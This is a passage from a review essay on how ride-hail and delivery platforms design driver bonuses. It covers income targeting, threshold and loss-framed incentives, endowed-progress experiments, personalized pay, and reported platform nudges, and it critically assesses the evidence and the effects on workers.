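An elasticity from these studies may not accurately predict the effect of a threshold bonus. Suppose a driver usually makes 18 evening trips a week and earns $12 on each. Design A adds $3 to every trip, or 25 percent. With an elasticity of 1.2, and assuming that trips rise in line with hours, she would make about 23 trips a week, roughly 30 percent more than before.

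Design B also averages $3 a trip at 20 trips, but we can't predict her response from the elasticity because the whole $60 depends on the twentieth trip. She would probably make two more trips and then stop. A colleague who usually makes ten trips would make about 13 under A, but under B he may ignore the offer because he would have to double his driving to get anything. The progress bar might change both predictions, and none of the studies so far included one.

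The Boston lease resembles a threshold because the driver must earn more than $280 in fares to come out ahead. But once she has paid for the lease, another $10 in fares is worth the same to her at $270 as at $290, unless she is loss-averse around the break-even point. Angrist and colleagues used the leases to measure how willing drivers were to risk a loss, and did not test whether they sped up near $280. Randomized trials that vary a bonus's threshold or wording are better suited to that question.

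### Bonuses for drivers who have targets

*The Incentive Game Under Target Effects in Ridesharing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) models how a platform should adjust its bonuses if it believes its drivers have daily income targets. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and knows that the other will respond. The platform chooses a bonus rate, and each driver sees it and decides how long to work, taking her target into account. The platform can therefore predict the hours that each possible rate would produce and choose the one that gives it the most capacity or profit.

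In this model, a higher bonus does not always produce more hours. For example, the driver from the taxi dispute who stops at exactly $240 works 12 hours at $20 an hour. If the platform adds a 20 percent bonus, she earns $24 an hour and stops after 10 hours. The platform pays her $240 either way but gets two fewer hours of driving with the bonus.

Farber's calculation implied that less extreme drivers stop at the target only when pay is in a middle range. Their hours can therefore rise, fall and rise again as the bonus grows. This is why a platform may do best to leave part of its bonus budget unspent, as Chen and colleagues found in their model.

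They then found evidence of income targeting in data from a large ride-hail platform and estimated targets for different kinds of drivers. They used those estimates to simulate better bonus rates. Compared with the platform's earlier bonuses, the best rates would increase capacity in peak hours by up to 26 percent and raise profit by $4.3 million a month. These model predictions depend on the estimated targets, which are as hard to tell from drivers' other commitments here as in the taxi data.

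Under the model, the platform also has a reason to hold pay down that is separate from saving money on trips drivers would make anyway. If a driver's target is $240, raising her pay can send her home early. A platform that knows this may decide to offer her a small bonus or none, even when it has money to spend. She would lose a raise because of her tendency to stop at her target, and would probably never know it.

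### Choosing whom to pay

A company has a reason to target its bonuses even if no driver has an income target. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) models bonuses for driving in particular zones. In its model, a small bonus most increases the chance of working among drivers who would be equally likely to work or stay home without it. Such models usually make the effect proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of working without a bonus. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Somebody who almost always drives on Friday nights will probably drive next Friday without a bonus, so the company gains little by paying her more.

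In *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023) studied both economic incentives and behavioral patterns, using 358 days of data from a New York ride-hail company. The company offered shared rides and paid most drivers a guaranteed hourly rate, regardless of how many passengers they carried. Each evening, it texted each driver their rates for the next day's six shifts. Some rates included a promotion, such as double pay for a shift. Unlike the taxi data, these records include the offers that drivers turned down by not working.

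The company sent bigger promotions to inactive drivers, who were less likely to work in the first place. This made higher pay seem to put drivers off, since a smaller share of those offered $65 an hour worked than of those offered $45. To correct for this, Allon and colleagues predicted each driver's offer from the offers to drivers of other kinds of vehicle who had made the same choice about that shift in the past. Separate teams set the pay for each kind of vehicle, so an SUV driver's offer should not depend on whatever kept a particular sedan driver from working.

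Their model has two steps. The first estimates whether a driver works a given shift:

chance of working rises or falls with a × hourly offer + b × income so far that day + c × hours so far that day + other factors.

The second uses similar factors to estimate how long she works if she turns up, and it corrects for the fact that people who turn up are not a random sample.

Within a day, the coefficient a on pay was positive, so drivers were more likely to work when pay was higher. The coefficient b on income so far was negative, which Allon and colleagues interpret as income targeting. The coefficient c on hours so far was positive, so drivers who had already worked longer were more likely to continue, an effect the paper calls inertia. In the taxi results, by contrast, longer hours made a driver more likely to stop.

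The pattern was much less consistent across whole days. From Tuesday to Friday, drivers who had earned more that week were more likely to work, and the negative effect of income appeared only at the weekend.

The evidence for income targeting is also weaker than it first appears. Drivers were paid by the hour, so two drivers who had worked the same number of hours differed in income only if their hourly rates differed. A negative b therefore means that drivers who had higher rates earlier in the day were less likely to take a later shift. They might have reached a target, but since they knew the day's rates the evening before, they may instead have planned to work the well-paid shifts and skip the others. Inertia has ordinary explanations too, such as having arranged child care for the whole day. Allon and colleagues tried several alternative methods and report similar results, but like the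 taxi economists, they can observe only what drivers do, not why they do it.

Their next step was to redesign the promotions. For each shift, their procedure works as follows:

1. Predict how likely each driver is to work at her base rate, given her earnings and hours so far and her other characteristics.
2. Compare that with a cutoff based on the share of drivers who usually work the shift. Anyone above the cutoff gets no promotion.
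3. For everyone else, divide the shortfall by the estimated effect of pay. The result is the smallest promotion expected to bring that driver in.
4. Offer promotions to the cheapest drivers first, and stop when the budget runs out.

In simulations, this brought in 22.1 percent more drivers for the same promotion budget, or kept the same number while cutting promotion costs by 30.1 percent. The results varied greatly from shift to shift, with 95 percent intervals of about 2 to 50 percent for extra drivers and less than 1 to about 64 percent for savings.

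The 22 percent compares the new procedure with the company's old one, so it includes every improvement, such as not paying drivers who would have come anyway, as well as any gain from exploiting income targets. In a separate simulation, a company that ignored both income targeting and inertia had 16.7 percent fewer drivers than one that used the full model. But that simulation assumed the full model was true, so, as Allon and colleagues point out, the company using it was bound to do better. Nobody sent the redesigned offers to real drivers.

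### Who keeps the gain

Under Allon and colleagues' procedure, only about 6 percent of available drivers would receive a promotion, but it would add about twice the base rate on average, compared with 0.58 times the base rate under the company's actual offers. The money would go to a few drivers who are almost persuaded to work, while those who turn up without being asked would get only the base rate. The procedure would also use inertia. When two drivers have earned the same amount so far, the one who has been out longer is predicted to need less extra pay to continue, although she is probably more tired.

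A driver can gain or lose from such targeting, depending on what the company knows about her. Suppose she usually stops after 18 trips. To make up for the extra time and tiredness, she would need $5 on top of her fares for the nineteenth trip and $10 for the twentieth. If the company wants 20 trips from her and must pay the same bonus on every trip, it has to offer $10 per trip, or $200 in total. If it can set a personal threshold at 20 trips, a single bonus of $16 is enough.

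Now suppose the company also knows she hates to leave a nearly finished goal, and that avoiding this feeling is worth $10 to her at the time. It can then offer $6, and she will still make the trips.

| Offer | Bonus she receives | Cost to her of two more trips | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on each of 20 trips | $200 | $15 | +$185 |
| $16 for reaching 20 trips | $16 | $15 | +$1 |
| $6 for reaching 20 trips, plus the pull of the goal | $6 | $15 | −$9 |

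Economists call the difference between the first two rows price discrimination. The company has learned the least she will accept and pays her just above it. She may resent this if she finds out, but she is still slightly better off than without the offer. In the third row, she ends up worse off than if she had gone home, provided that the pull of the goal is only a passing discomfort. If she enjoys finishing, the table should also count that satisfaction, and she gains $1. The company's profit is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would not help a system maximize profit.

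None of the ride-hail studies provides an entry in the last column for drivers with targets. The $4.3 million a month that Chen and colleagues report is the platform's profit. The 30 percent saving in Allon and colleagues' simulations is money that drivers as a group would no longer receive, even though the same number would be working.

Prices that are the same for everyone can also help some drivers at others' expense. The South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* describes a study in Guangzhou and Shenzhen in which surge pricing benefited part-time drivers, who could choose the best hours, and reduced the earnings of full-time drivers. But a driver can at least see a surge and decide whether it is worth her while, whereas a personal threshold is based on information about her that she does not have.

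### Lyft's guarantee

In February 2024 Lyft introduced a pay guarantee that involved no personal thresholds. Drivers would receive at least 70 percent of what their riders paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. If riders had paid $1,000 after those fees and the driver had earned $660, Lyft would add $40. Lyft also began to show drivers what the rider had paid and how much Lyft had kept for every ride. Before that, drivers saw only their own earnings.

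Lyft introduced the change in some large markets three months before the rest of the country. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) used data on 47 million rides to compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in two neighboring markets. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research. Estimates of the increase in drivers' weekly hours ranged from 8.6 to 33.3 percent, depending on the method.

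The lower end of this wide range is probably more reliable. Drivers from neighboring markets came under the new policy by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so all of them were working that week, while some of the drivers they were compared with were not. Li and colleagues used weighting and comparisons near the border to reduce this problem. The 8.6 percent estimate avoids more of it because it compares 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers with their own behavior in the same weeks a year earlier.

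Li and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the information. Some drivers had received more than 70 percent in every week before the change, so the guarantee should have added nothing to their usual pay. Their hours still rose by 30.7 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for the others. They conclude that transparency had an effect of its own. That may well be right, but a driver who has never needed a guarantee can still value having one, as people value insurance they don't claim on. Both figures also come from the method that gives the largest estimates.

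Drivers seem to have used what they learned. The share of their trips that began in busy areas rose by about 17 percent and the share in peak hours by about 7 percent, and they canceled slightly more accepted trips. Their hourly earnings rose by at least 18.1 percent, and Lyft's revenue per hour from them rose by at least 10.5 percent. Part of both increases may reflect drivers working in more weeks, because a week without driving counts as zero. Drivers also spent more of their working time with passengers, so there was more money to share.

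A company can therefore tell its drivers more about their pay without losing their labor, at least when the news is fairly good. But Lyft was showing drivers how it divided a fare. A driver who learns that Lyft kept $6 of a $20 ride can use that figure to choose her next trip. If she learned instead that a model had set her bonus target at 20 trips because she usually stops at 18, she might go home after 18.

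## Experiments on goals, progress and loss-framed pay

The ride-hail experiments changed how much drivers earned per trip. To learn what the progress bar in design B or the advance credit in design C adds, an experimenter has to keep the money the same and change only how it is presented. Researchers have done this with coffee drinkers, teachers, car dealers and factory workers, and have recently tested related schemes on food delivery workers. A nearly finished goal seems to speed people up. Loss-framed pay looked impressive at first but has done worse in the field. Few of these researchers checked whether the participants were better off afterwards.

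### Stamps that nobody earned

Kivetz and colleagues ran their best-known test at a café on a university campus. Customers got one stamp per visit if they bought coffee, and ten stamps earned them a free one. The customers didn't know that the stamps carried serial numbers, which the researchers used to date each purchase. On 949 completed cards, the gap between purchases was on average 0.7 days, or 20 percent, shorter at the end of the card than at the beginning. The average card took 24.6 days to fill, nearly five days less than it would have taken at the opening pace.

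People may drink more coffee as a term goes on, or get into the habit. Completed cards also come only from customers who stayed interested. The researchers therefore bought 73 cards back from other customers, finished or not, and paid another 42 customers to carry a card that earned no free coffee. Most persuasively, customers slowed down once they had their free coffee, then sped up again as the next card filled, which would not happen if they were only forming a habit.

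That still leaves ordinary impatience. A free coffee two purchases away is worth more today than one nine purchases away, so a customer who likes her rewards soon has a reason to hurry near the end. To deal with this, Kivetz and colleagues gave some customers a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it. Both cards require ten purchases, but if people respond to the proportion of the distance that remains, the 12-stamp card should feel closer to completion throughout:

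| Coffees bought | Distance left on the 10-stamp card | Distance left on the 12-stamp card |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 42% |
| 9 | 10% | 8% |

Customers with the 12-stamp card finished in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 for the others, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. Both groups had the same number of coffees left to buy for the same reward, so neither money nor impatience explains the difference.

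Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze found something similar at a car wash, in *The Endowed Progress Effect* (2006). They handed out 300 loyalty cards. Half the cards needed eight stamps, and the other half needed ten but came with two already stamped. Of the customers who started from nothing, 19 percent completed the card, compared with 34 percent of those with the head start. The effect depended partly on whether customers were given a reason for the free stamps.

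The experiments don't establish whether the customers were better off. Someone who would have bought ten coffees anyway got her free one sooner. But a customer who would otherwise have dropped the card paid for extra car washes, and neither experiment measured how much she wanted them. Kivetz and colleagues found that customers who sped up more were likelier to stay in the program and quicker to start another card. This is some evidence that they were content with the program, though a person who loves coffee would probably do both.

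The researchers also studied a website that gave people reward certificates for rating songs. As users approached a reward, they visited more often, rated more songs per visit and kept going longer. Rating songs is closer to driving because users give up time rather than money. But rating songs at home for another ten minutes is much easier than driving an evening trip at the end of a long shift.

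### How big is λ?

The standard figure for loss aversion comes from a 1992 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who estimated a median loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of about 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, reanalyzed raw data from experiments in which people accepted or refused gambles, and estimated 1.31.

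Under design C, losing the credited $60 weighs on the driver as much as missing a gain of about $118 at the higher average, or about $79 at the lower one. At the lower average, C is still a stronger incentive than B, but not by much.

Some critics doubt that there is a general λ to estimate. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that losses weigh more than gains only in some situations, and that much of the classic evidence could reflect a preference for leaving things as they are. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart varied the ranges of possible gains and losses that people saw, and their results are particularly hard to reconcile with a general λ. People looked loss-averse when the gains covered a wider range than the losses, but not when the ranges were equal, and the effect reversed when the losses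 covered the wider range.

If that is right, when a company estimates each driver's λ from her past responses, the estimate partly reflects the offers it has shown her. The company might then attribute the estimate to her character, even though different offers would change it.

### Bonuses paid in advance

In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012), Tanjim Hossain and John List tested loss-framed pay at a Chinese electronics factory. They promised some workers a bonus for each week they met a production target. They told others that the bonus was provisionally theirs and that they would lose part of it for each week they missed the target. Output rose under both versions. Among teams, it rose about 1 percent more under the loss version, and the effect did not fade during the experiment.

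Workers under either version could earn extra money, so most probably gained from taking part. The loss framing is harder to defend on those grounds. Teams produced 1 percent more under it, but workers were paid for the increase only if it carried their team over its target.

Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion*, found much larger effects among teachers near Chicago. Some teachers received money at the start of the school year and had to return it if their students did not improve enough. Their students' math scores rose by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Teachers who could earn the same amount at the end of the year produced smaller gains, which were not statistically significant. For a while, this was the strongest evidence for design C.

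Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) then found the opposite, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*. They randomized whether 294 car dealerships got their sales bonuses before or after the sales period, with the same targets and amounts. Paying in advance cut sales by about 5 percent, or $45 million over four months. They suggest that dealers who are more anxious to keep a bonus also have more reason to game the target by hitting it in ways that don't increase total sales.

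In *A Reassessment of the Potential for Loss-Framed Incentive Contracts to Increase Productivity* (2022), Paul Ferraro and J. Dustin Tracy combined the existing experiments and found that loss framing raised output by 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory but by only 0.02 in the field. If drivers' weekly trip totals had a standard deviation of ten, the laboratory effect would be about three extra trips a week, and the field effect would be one extra trip every five weeks.

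Ferraro and Tracy also found signs that laboratory studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They ran a new laboratory experiment designed to avoid earlier weaknesses and found an effect of 0.12. Small samples and selective publication may therefore explain more of the gap between laboratory and field results than the artificiality of the laboratory does. Whatever the cause, a company that adopts C because of the early studies is likely to be disappointed.

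Yaraghi, Ramesh and Tayi (2024), in *Pay, Pat, and Clawback*, tested loss framing on gig workers at a large on-demand platform. They ran 12 micro-randomized trials, in which the same person is randomized repeatedly. Workers were offered money, a nonmonetary reward or both, and some of the rewards were presented as things the worker could lose. Loss framing made nonmonetary rewards more effective but had no significant effect on monetary ones. Adding a nonmonetary reward to a monetary one made the money less effective. *The surprising way to motivate digital gig economy workers*, University at Buffalo's summary of the research, suggests that low-paid workers feel shortchanged when they get a nonmonetary reward instead of more pay.

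These trials measured participation, which is what the platform wanted, and not whether workers earned more per hour. Still, workers if anything clung to a badge more than to $60, the opposite of what one might have expected.

### What workers choose

A worker who knows an advance bonus will make her anxious should prefer an ordinary one. Several experiments have tested this, with conflicting results.

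In *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt offered online workers a job with identical pay, described either as a bonus for success or as a penalty for failure. Workers were 25 percent more likely to accept the penalty version. In *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?* (2017), Imas, Sadoff and Samek also found that people preferred the loss version, and that they worked harder under it. But in Ferraro and Tracy's experiment, most workers preferred the gain version, and loss framing detectably raised output only among the roughly 20 percent who preferred it.

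Why workers choose C matters more here than what percentage do. Imas and colleagues suggest that people use the threat of a loss to make themselves work, much as someone might give a friend $50 to keep until she has finished her thesis. C would help such a worker. De Quidt suggests that the penalty version may instead draw workers' attention with its higher base pay. If a worker signs up because $60 is already in her account, without taking in how easily she could lose it, her choice should not reassure a critic of the scheme.

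Workers' choices between contracts also reveal what they expect to produce. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) applies this idea to the Boston lease experiment, where a driver who expected a slow week had a good reason to refuse the lease, whatever she felt about losses. To find out whether workers like loss-framed pay, researchers would want to let them try both versions for some months and then choose again, because most of the choices in these experiments came before workers had long experience of either.

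### Goals without money

A platform can also ask workers to set goals for themselves and pay nothing for reaching them. Min, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Set a Goal for Yourself?*, tried this with workers on a large food-delivery platform. Some chose a target number of orders and others a target revenue. Both kinds of goal raised effort by about the same amount, but workers reached revenue goals less often because they set them too high.

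A self-set goal seems the least suspicious incentive in this literature, because the worker picks the number and can ignore it. It may also benefit her. In Min and colleagues' model, a goal helps a worker with a self-control problem do what she had meant to do. But their headline results concern effort, performance and how often workers reached their goals, not whether the goals left workers better off. A rider who makes extra deliveries to meet her goal earns the usual pay for them but no bonus for reaching it. If she set the goal too optimistically, she may also end up tired and feeling that she failed.

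Students seem to have the same difficulty. Rezaei, Sonnabend and Westbrock (2025), in *Overconfidence and Goal-Setting*, suggest that goal-setting often disappoints because people choose overambitious goals to protect their self-image. Clark, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, ran two experiments with almost 4,000 students. In one, students set goals for their performance in a course, and in the other they set goals for the number of practice exams they would complete. The practice goals worked better. Students have more direct control over how many practice exams they complete than over their grades.

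Likewise, a rider has more control over how many orders she completes than over how much they pay, so Min and colleagues recommend setting goals for orders rather than revenue. Uber's Quest Goals did the opposite in 2024, switching from a trip count to an earnings total. The comparison is loose because Quest pays for success and Uber sets the tiers, but a driver choosing a tier could well make the same mistake as the riders in Min and colleagues' study.

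### Daily targets and streaks in Thailand

Design B has had something close to a field test. Sinchaisri (2026), in *Designing & Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, reports a two-month experiment with a Thai food-delivery company in 30 regions outside Bangkok. Each week, all riders in a region faced either ordinary pay or ordinary pay plus one of four bonuses:

- **Daily orders:** a bonus for completing a set number of deliveries that day.
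- **Daily hours:** a bonus for being online for a set number of hours that day, some of them at peak times.
- **Streak orders:** a bonus for meeting the daily delivery target on every day of a segment of the week.
- **Streak hours:** a bonus for meeting the hours target on a set number of days in the week.

According to Sinchaisri's working paper on the experiment, the company adjusted the thresholds for each of three tiers of riders so that less active riders could reach them. Each month began with a week without these bonuses, and the experiment ran for the next two weeks.

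The bonuses hardly changed how long riders stayed online but had more effect on which jobs they took. The share of offered deliveries that riders accepted rose by 1.3 percentage points under daily hours, 3.2 under daily orders, 3.5 under streak hours and 6.2 under streak orders. Accepting more jobs means riders wait less, but as the working paper notes, the extra jobs may be less attractive. Sinchaisri's results do not include hourly earnings. Riders had no say in which scheme they got.

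Under daily orders, 58.8 percent of riders who reached the target stopped within three further deliveries, and more than one in five stopped exactly at it. This looks like the income target that economists spent two decades looking for in taxi records, but the company set this one. Stopping there doesn't require any special psychology, since a tired rider who has just secured the bonus has good reason to go home.

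Riders were much less inclined to stop at the daily threshold under streak orders. Sinchaisri attributes this to the value of continuing the streak. But once a rider has met the day's requirement, she can extend the streak only by returning the next day, so its value doesn't explain why she would keep delivering. Riders on a streak may get into a rhythm or want a margin for error in the count, or the thresholds may have come at a different point in their day.

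Sinchaisri's main claim is that the same bonus works differently depending on what came before. Ten of the regions were "swing" markets, which the company classed between those where it was doing well and those where it was doing badly. There, the effect of streak orders on acceptance varied widely:

| Bonus in the previous week | Change in acceptance under streak orders |
|---|---|
| Daily hours | +22.5 points |
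| Streak hours | +14.0 points |
| None | +9.1 points |
| Daily orders | −0.7 points |

In Sinchaisri's model, last week's bonus affects the next one in two ways. Working more days makes it easier for riders to log on again, which helps the next bonus, but earning more raises their reference point, the pay they expect, which hurts it. The loss from a higher reference point is the increase times the extra weight on shortfalls times the chance of falling short. If λ is 2, the extra weight is 1, so a rider whose reference point has risen by $10 and who has a 60 percent chance of earning less than it feels $6 worse off under the next scheme before she makes any deliveries.

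The theory is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. According to the working paper's assignment schedule, only one swing region went from daily hours to streak orders (Nakhon Si Thammarat, in July), and only one went from daily orders to streak orders (Prachinburi, in August). The 23-point gap is therefore the difference between one region in one week and another region in another week. A festival, a storm or a rival's promotion could explain much of it. Across all 30 regions, the sequence of the bonuses made no clear difference to acceptance or completed deliveries.

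Sinchaisri nevertheless draws practical advice from the results. A platform should diagnose the state of its workforce and choose the next bonus accordingly. Where riders tend to stop at a daily goal, it should use streaks, and after a week of high earnings, it should taper the bonus so that the next one doesn't disappoint. A model designing the incentives could follow this advice automatically. It would then be managing riders' reference points from week to week, and a rider who saw only the current offer couldn't notice. Success would presumably be measured as in the working paper, by the platform's cost for each extra hour of work. On that measure, bonuses for hours generally did better than bonuses for orders.

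### A trial without results

Lim (2025) registered a trial, *Peer Information and Incentives in the Gig Economy*, designed to compare designs A and B directly among about 2,000 rideshare drivers. Each driver was to get, in random order, one week with no bonus, one with a bonus for completing a set number of trips on a given day, and one with a percentage added to a day's earnings. The planned measures include hours, hourly earnings, and survey answers on stress, satisfaction and motivation. The bonus weeks were due to finish by November 2025, but the registry shows no results, and Lim's website lists a paper on peer information at work as still in progress.

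*Designing Peer Information and Testing Income Targeting in the Gig Economy* (Lim, 2026) is a registered follow-up with about 2,900 of the same drivers, and it also has no posted results. The experiment raises trip earnings by 10 percent on one day and 20 percent on another. Half the drivers learn of the raise in advance and half on the day. This design should help resolve the taxi dispute, because if reference points follow expectations, only the surprised drivers should be inclined to stop early.

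The follow-up also bears on manipulation. Some drivers see the average earnings of ten randomly chosen colleagues who work similar hours. Others see the average of ten drawn from lower earners, because Lim's earlier estimates suggest that this comparison will increase work more. Every figure is accurate, but the researcher has adjusted whom the drivers compare themselves with.

### Exposure for years

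It is hard to extrapolate from these experiments to a driver who may look at a progress bar every working day for five years, because the participants had their incentives for much less time. Café customers filled a card or two, the Thai riders had each bonus for a week at a time, the car dealers had theirs for four months, and the teachers had theirs for a school year.

The effect could fade. Hossain and List saw no fading at the factory, but Goette, Han and Lim (2025), in *The Dynamics of Goal-Setting*, found that past failure can weaken it. They gave students in two residential colleges moderate or hard goals for saving resources, and at first both worked about equally well. When they then moved everyone to a goal of intermediate difficulty, the effect fell by 30 percent in the group that had struggled with hard goals. A driver who has missed several personal thresholds might likewise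 stop trying, or stop believing that the company sets them fairly.

Advance credits could also become less effective over time. The first time $60 appears in her account, a driver may feel she has been given something. After a year of Monday credits, she knows she keeps the money about half the time and may start to see it as a lottery ticket. In that case C would end up close to B. But if she has started to count on the money for rent, losing it would hurt more than it did in the first week. A short trial can't show which of these would happen.

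Some harms also build up too slowly to appear in a trial. If a driver sleeps half an hour less one night to make one more trip, no reasonable trial would detect the consequences, but a hundred such nights could harm the driver. Drivers who find the pressure intolerable will also leave, so a survey of those who remain after three years would overstate the scheme's popularity.

Finally, an experimenter has to hold an incentive fixed to measure it, while a system that learns from responses keeps changing it. If a driver learns to ignore the bar, the system detects this in her data and tries a streak, a countdown or a message about $200 instead. Getting used to a device protects her against that device, but it may not help her much against a system that replaces devices when they stop working. None of these experiments exposed participants to such a system.

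## Reports of how platforms steer drivers

Outsiders learn which techniques a company uses to steer its drivers mostly from drivers and former managers, and lately from data that drivers have requested about themselves. Experiments can measure the effect of a technique such as a progress bar, but they don't show which ones a company uses. In *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility*, David Weil (2026) writes that Uber and Lyft guard their records as trade secrets, so most researchers have to rely on surveys that take great effort to collect. Weil was the lead expert witness for Massachusetts in a suit over drivers' employment status, which makes him hardly neutral but also gave him a rare look at the records.

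### The 2017 investigation

The message about $200 resembles a real one. *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons* (Noam Scheiber, 2017), a New York Times investigation, describes a Florida driver who tried to log off on the morning of New Year's Day. The app displayed a message that he was $10 short of $330 in net earnings, with a prompt to confirm that he wanted to stop. It showed a button for going offline and another, already highlighted, for continuing to drive.

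Other drivers had seen similar messages for months. Some messages mentioned an arbitrary sum for the day, and others mentioned what the driver had earned by the same point a week earlier. The second kind is cleverer, because a driver may already half expect to match last week's earnings, as in Crawford and Meng's model, but has no reason to care about an arbitrary sum such as $330.

Uber also offered drivers their next trip before they had finished the current one, a practice called forward dispatch. Scheiber compared it to the way Netflix automatically starts the next episode. After some drivers complained that the trips never stopped, even for a bathroom break, Uber added a pause button. But the queue restarted with the next trip, so drivers who disliked it had to keep pausing it. Forward dispatch also reduces the time drivers spend waiting without pay and gets passengers a car sooner.

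The app also awarded badges with little or no monetary value, such as a sparkling diamond for excellent service. Some male managers in local offices texted drivers under women's names because more drivers responded when they did. A former manager in Dallas recalled that "Laura" would tell drivers a concert was about to end and suggest that they head over. The tip may have been accurate and worth money to a driver, but Laura didn't exist. The managers tried this tactic, saw that it worked and kept using it, much as an automated system would, though they needed no algorithm to do it.

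Uber acknowledged it had experimented with female personas. Its spokesman said the company shows drivers where demand is high and gives them incentives to drive more, but that "any driver can stop work literally at the tap of a button." This is a good answer to a charge of coercion but a weaker one to a complaint about the log-off message, because that message appeared when the driver tapped the button.

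Scheiber also reported on a test at Lyft. Consultants showed some new drivers how much more they could earn by switching from a slow period to a busy one, and showed others how much they were losing by not switching. The loss version persuaded more drivers to switch, but Lyft decided not to use it. Somebody at Lyft evidently had misgivings about it, and an automated loop may not include a person who could object.

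Geoffrey Manne soon responded to the article with a critical commentary, *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers* (2017). Its title suggests the main objection, that companies have always tried to motivate their workers. An Uber badge is not very different from a plaque for the salesperson of the month. The log-off message is harder to defend this way, because a foreman can't show every worker a figure specific to them as they leave each evening and record who goes back to work.

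### Control of the screen

Scheiber's examples fit an argument researchers had already begun to make about the app itself. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied Uber drivers' experiences for nine months and found that the company had significant indirect control over how they worked. Uber knew far more than the drivers did about passengers, prices and other drivers, and decided how much of this to show them, so it did not have to give them orders.

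In *The Taking Economy*, Calo and Rosenblat (2017) extended the argument to companies such as Airbnb and Lyft, and proposed updating consumer protection law in response. They worry about the combination of data and design. A shopkeeper may know a customer's habits, but the customer can look around the shop and compare prices next door, whereas a driver sees the market mainly through a screen that the company designs. The company can also learn from her behavior which version of the screen affects her most. She can't easily tell whether a map of busy areas simply shows demand or whether the company has adjusted it to get her to move.

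The argument is convincing about what platforms could do, but less so about what they actually do. *The Taking Economy*, DataEthics' summary of the paper, says the evidence that companies use this power against people is preliminary. Many drivers also keep a second company's app open, which gives them some way to check the first. The same control can also help drivers, as it seems to have done when Lyft began showing them how it divided each fare.

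### Different offers for different drivers

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2023) argues that platforms have applied personalized pricing to pay. She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on factors such as location, behavior and demand. Her evidence comes from more than eight years of research among Uber and Lyft drivers organizing for better conditions, mostly around San Francisco.

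Drivers told Dubal that surge rates differed between people in the same area, and that quests differed too. A driver might be offered between $50 and $200 for completing 100 rides in a week, while some colleagues were offered a different sum or nothing. Drivers can compare their phones, so their reports are good evidence that offers varied, but much weaker evidence of why. The company might have fitted each offer to a driver's habits, as in design D, run a randomized experiment, or tried to win back people who had stopped driving.

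The radio station WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drove for Uber sat in one room with their apps open and saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one of them slightly higher pay. They could only guess at the reason. Dubal takes such differences as signs of personalized pay, and she may be right, but the brothers' comparison can't rule out random variation or small differences in timing.

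Dubal's definition is also very broad. It covers a bonus that a model has fitted to one driver's weaknesses, but also a surge that pays every driver on the same street the same extra amount, because their hourly earnings will differ from those of drivers elsewhere. Even a uniform formula can produce unequal pay. Dubal discusses a study, co-written by Uber's economist Jonathan Hall, that attributed the gap between men's and women's hourly earnings to experience, driving speed and differences in surge pay and waiting time. She replies that Uber wrote the rules that turn such differences into pay. Her complaint about the rules is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the company targeted anyone.

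Dubal's research describes a driver she calls Domingo, who had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus and had already budgeted the money for groceries. At ten at night, in a popular area, he waited 45 minutes for the last ride. He suspected the app was passing him over in favor of drivers who were further from a bonus, but added, "No way to verify that." Dubal recorded similar complaints 28 times in her interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022.

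Uber would save $100 if Domingo gave up, so it had a motive to make him wait. But it was near the end of the week, when other drivers were probably out finishing their own Quests, leaving fewer rides for each. People also remember a long wait before the 96th ride better than one before the 40th. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to compare his wait with those of nearby drivers who had no Quest that night.

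Many drivers also suspected that Uber invented surges to lure them to places where it wanted cars. One told Dubal that fares at San Francisco's airport would triple on his screen when no flights were arriving, then return to normal once the parking lot had filled. The lack of flights is better evidence of a fake surge than the return to normal fares, because a real surge would also end once enough cars arrived. Drivers texted one another warnings about "fake" surges. Dubal also cites management researchers who proposed that platforms could gain by misreporting demand, which again establishes a motive but not that any company acted on it.

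Dubal writes that income targets were "the primary way in which workers in my research structured their work." Very few drivers in the taxi dispute's trip records follow a strict daily target, but both findings can be true, because a driver can plan around a target without stopping the moment she reaches it. Her target may also come from her bills. One of Dubal's drivers, Nicole Moore, made about $200 a day when she started, then $150, and eventually struggled to make $100, so she added a day a week to pay her mortgage. Moore worked more as her pay fell, as a target earner would, but loss aversion isn't needed to explain this. Standard economics also allows for a driver to work longer after a lasting pay cut, because the cut makes her poorer.

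### What drivers' own records show

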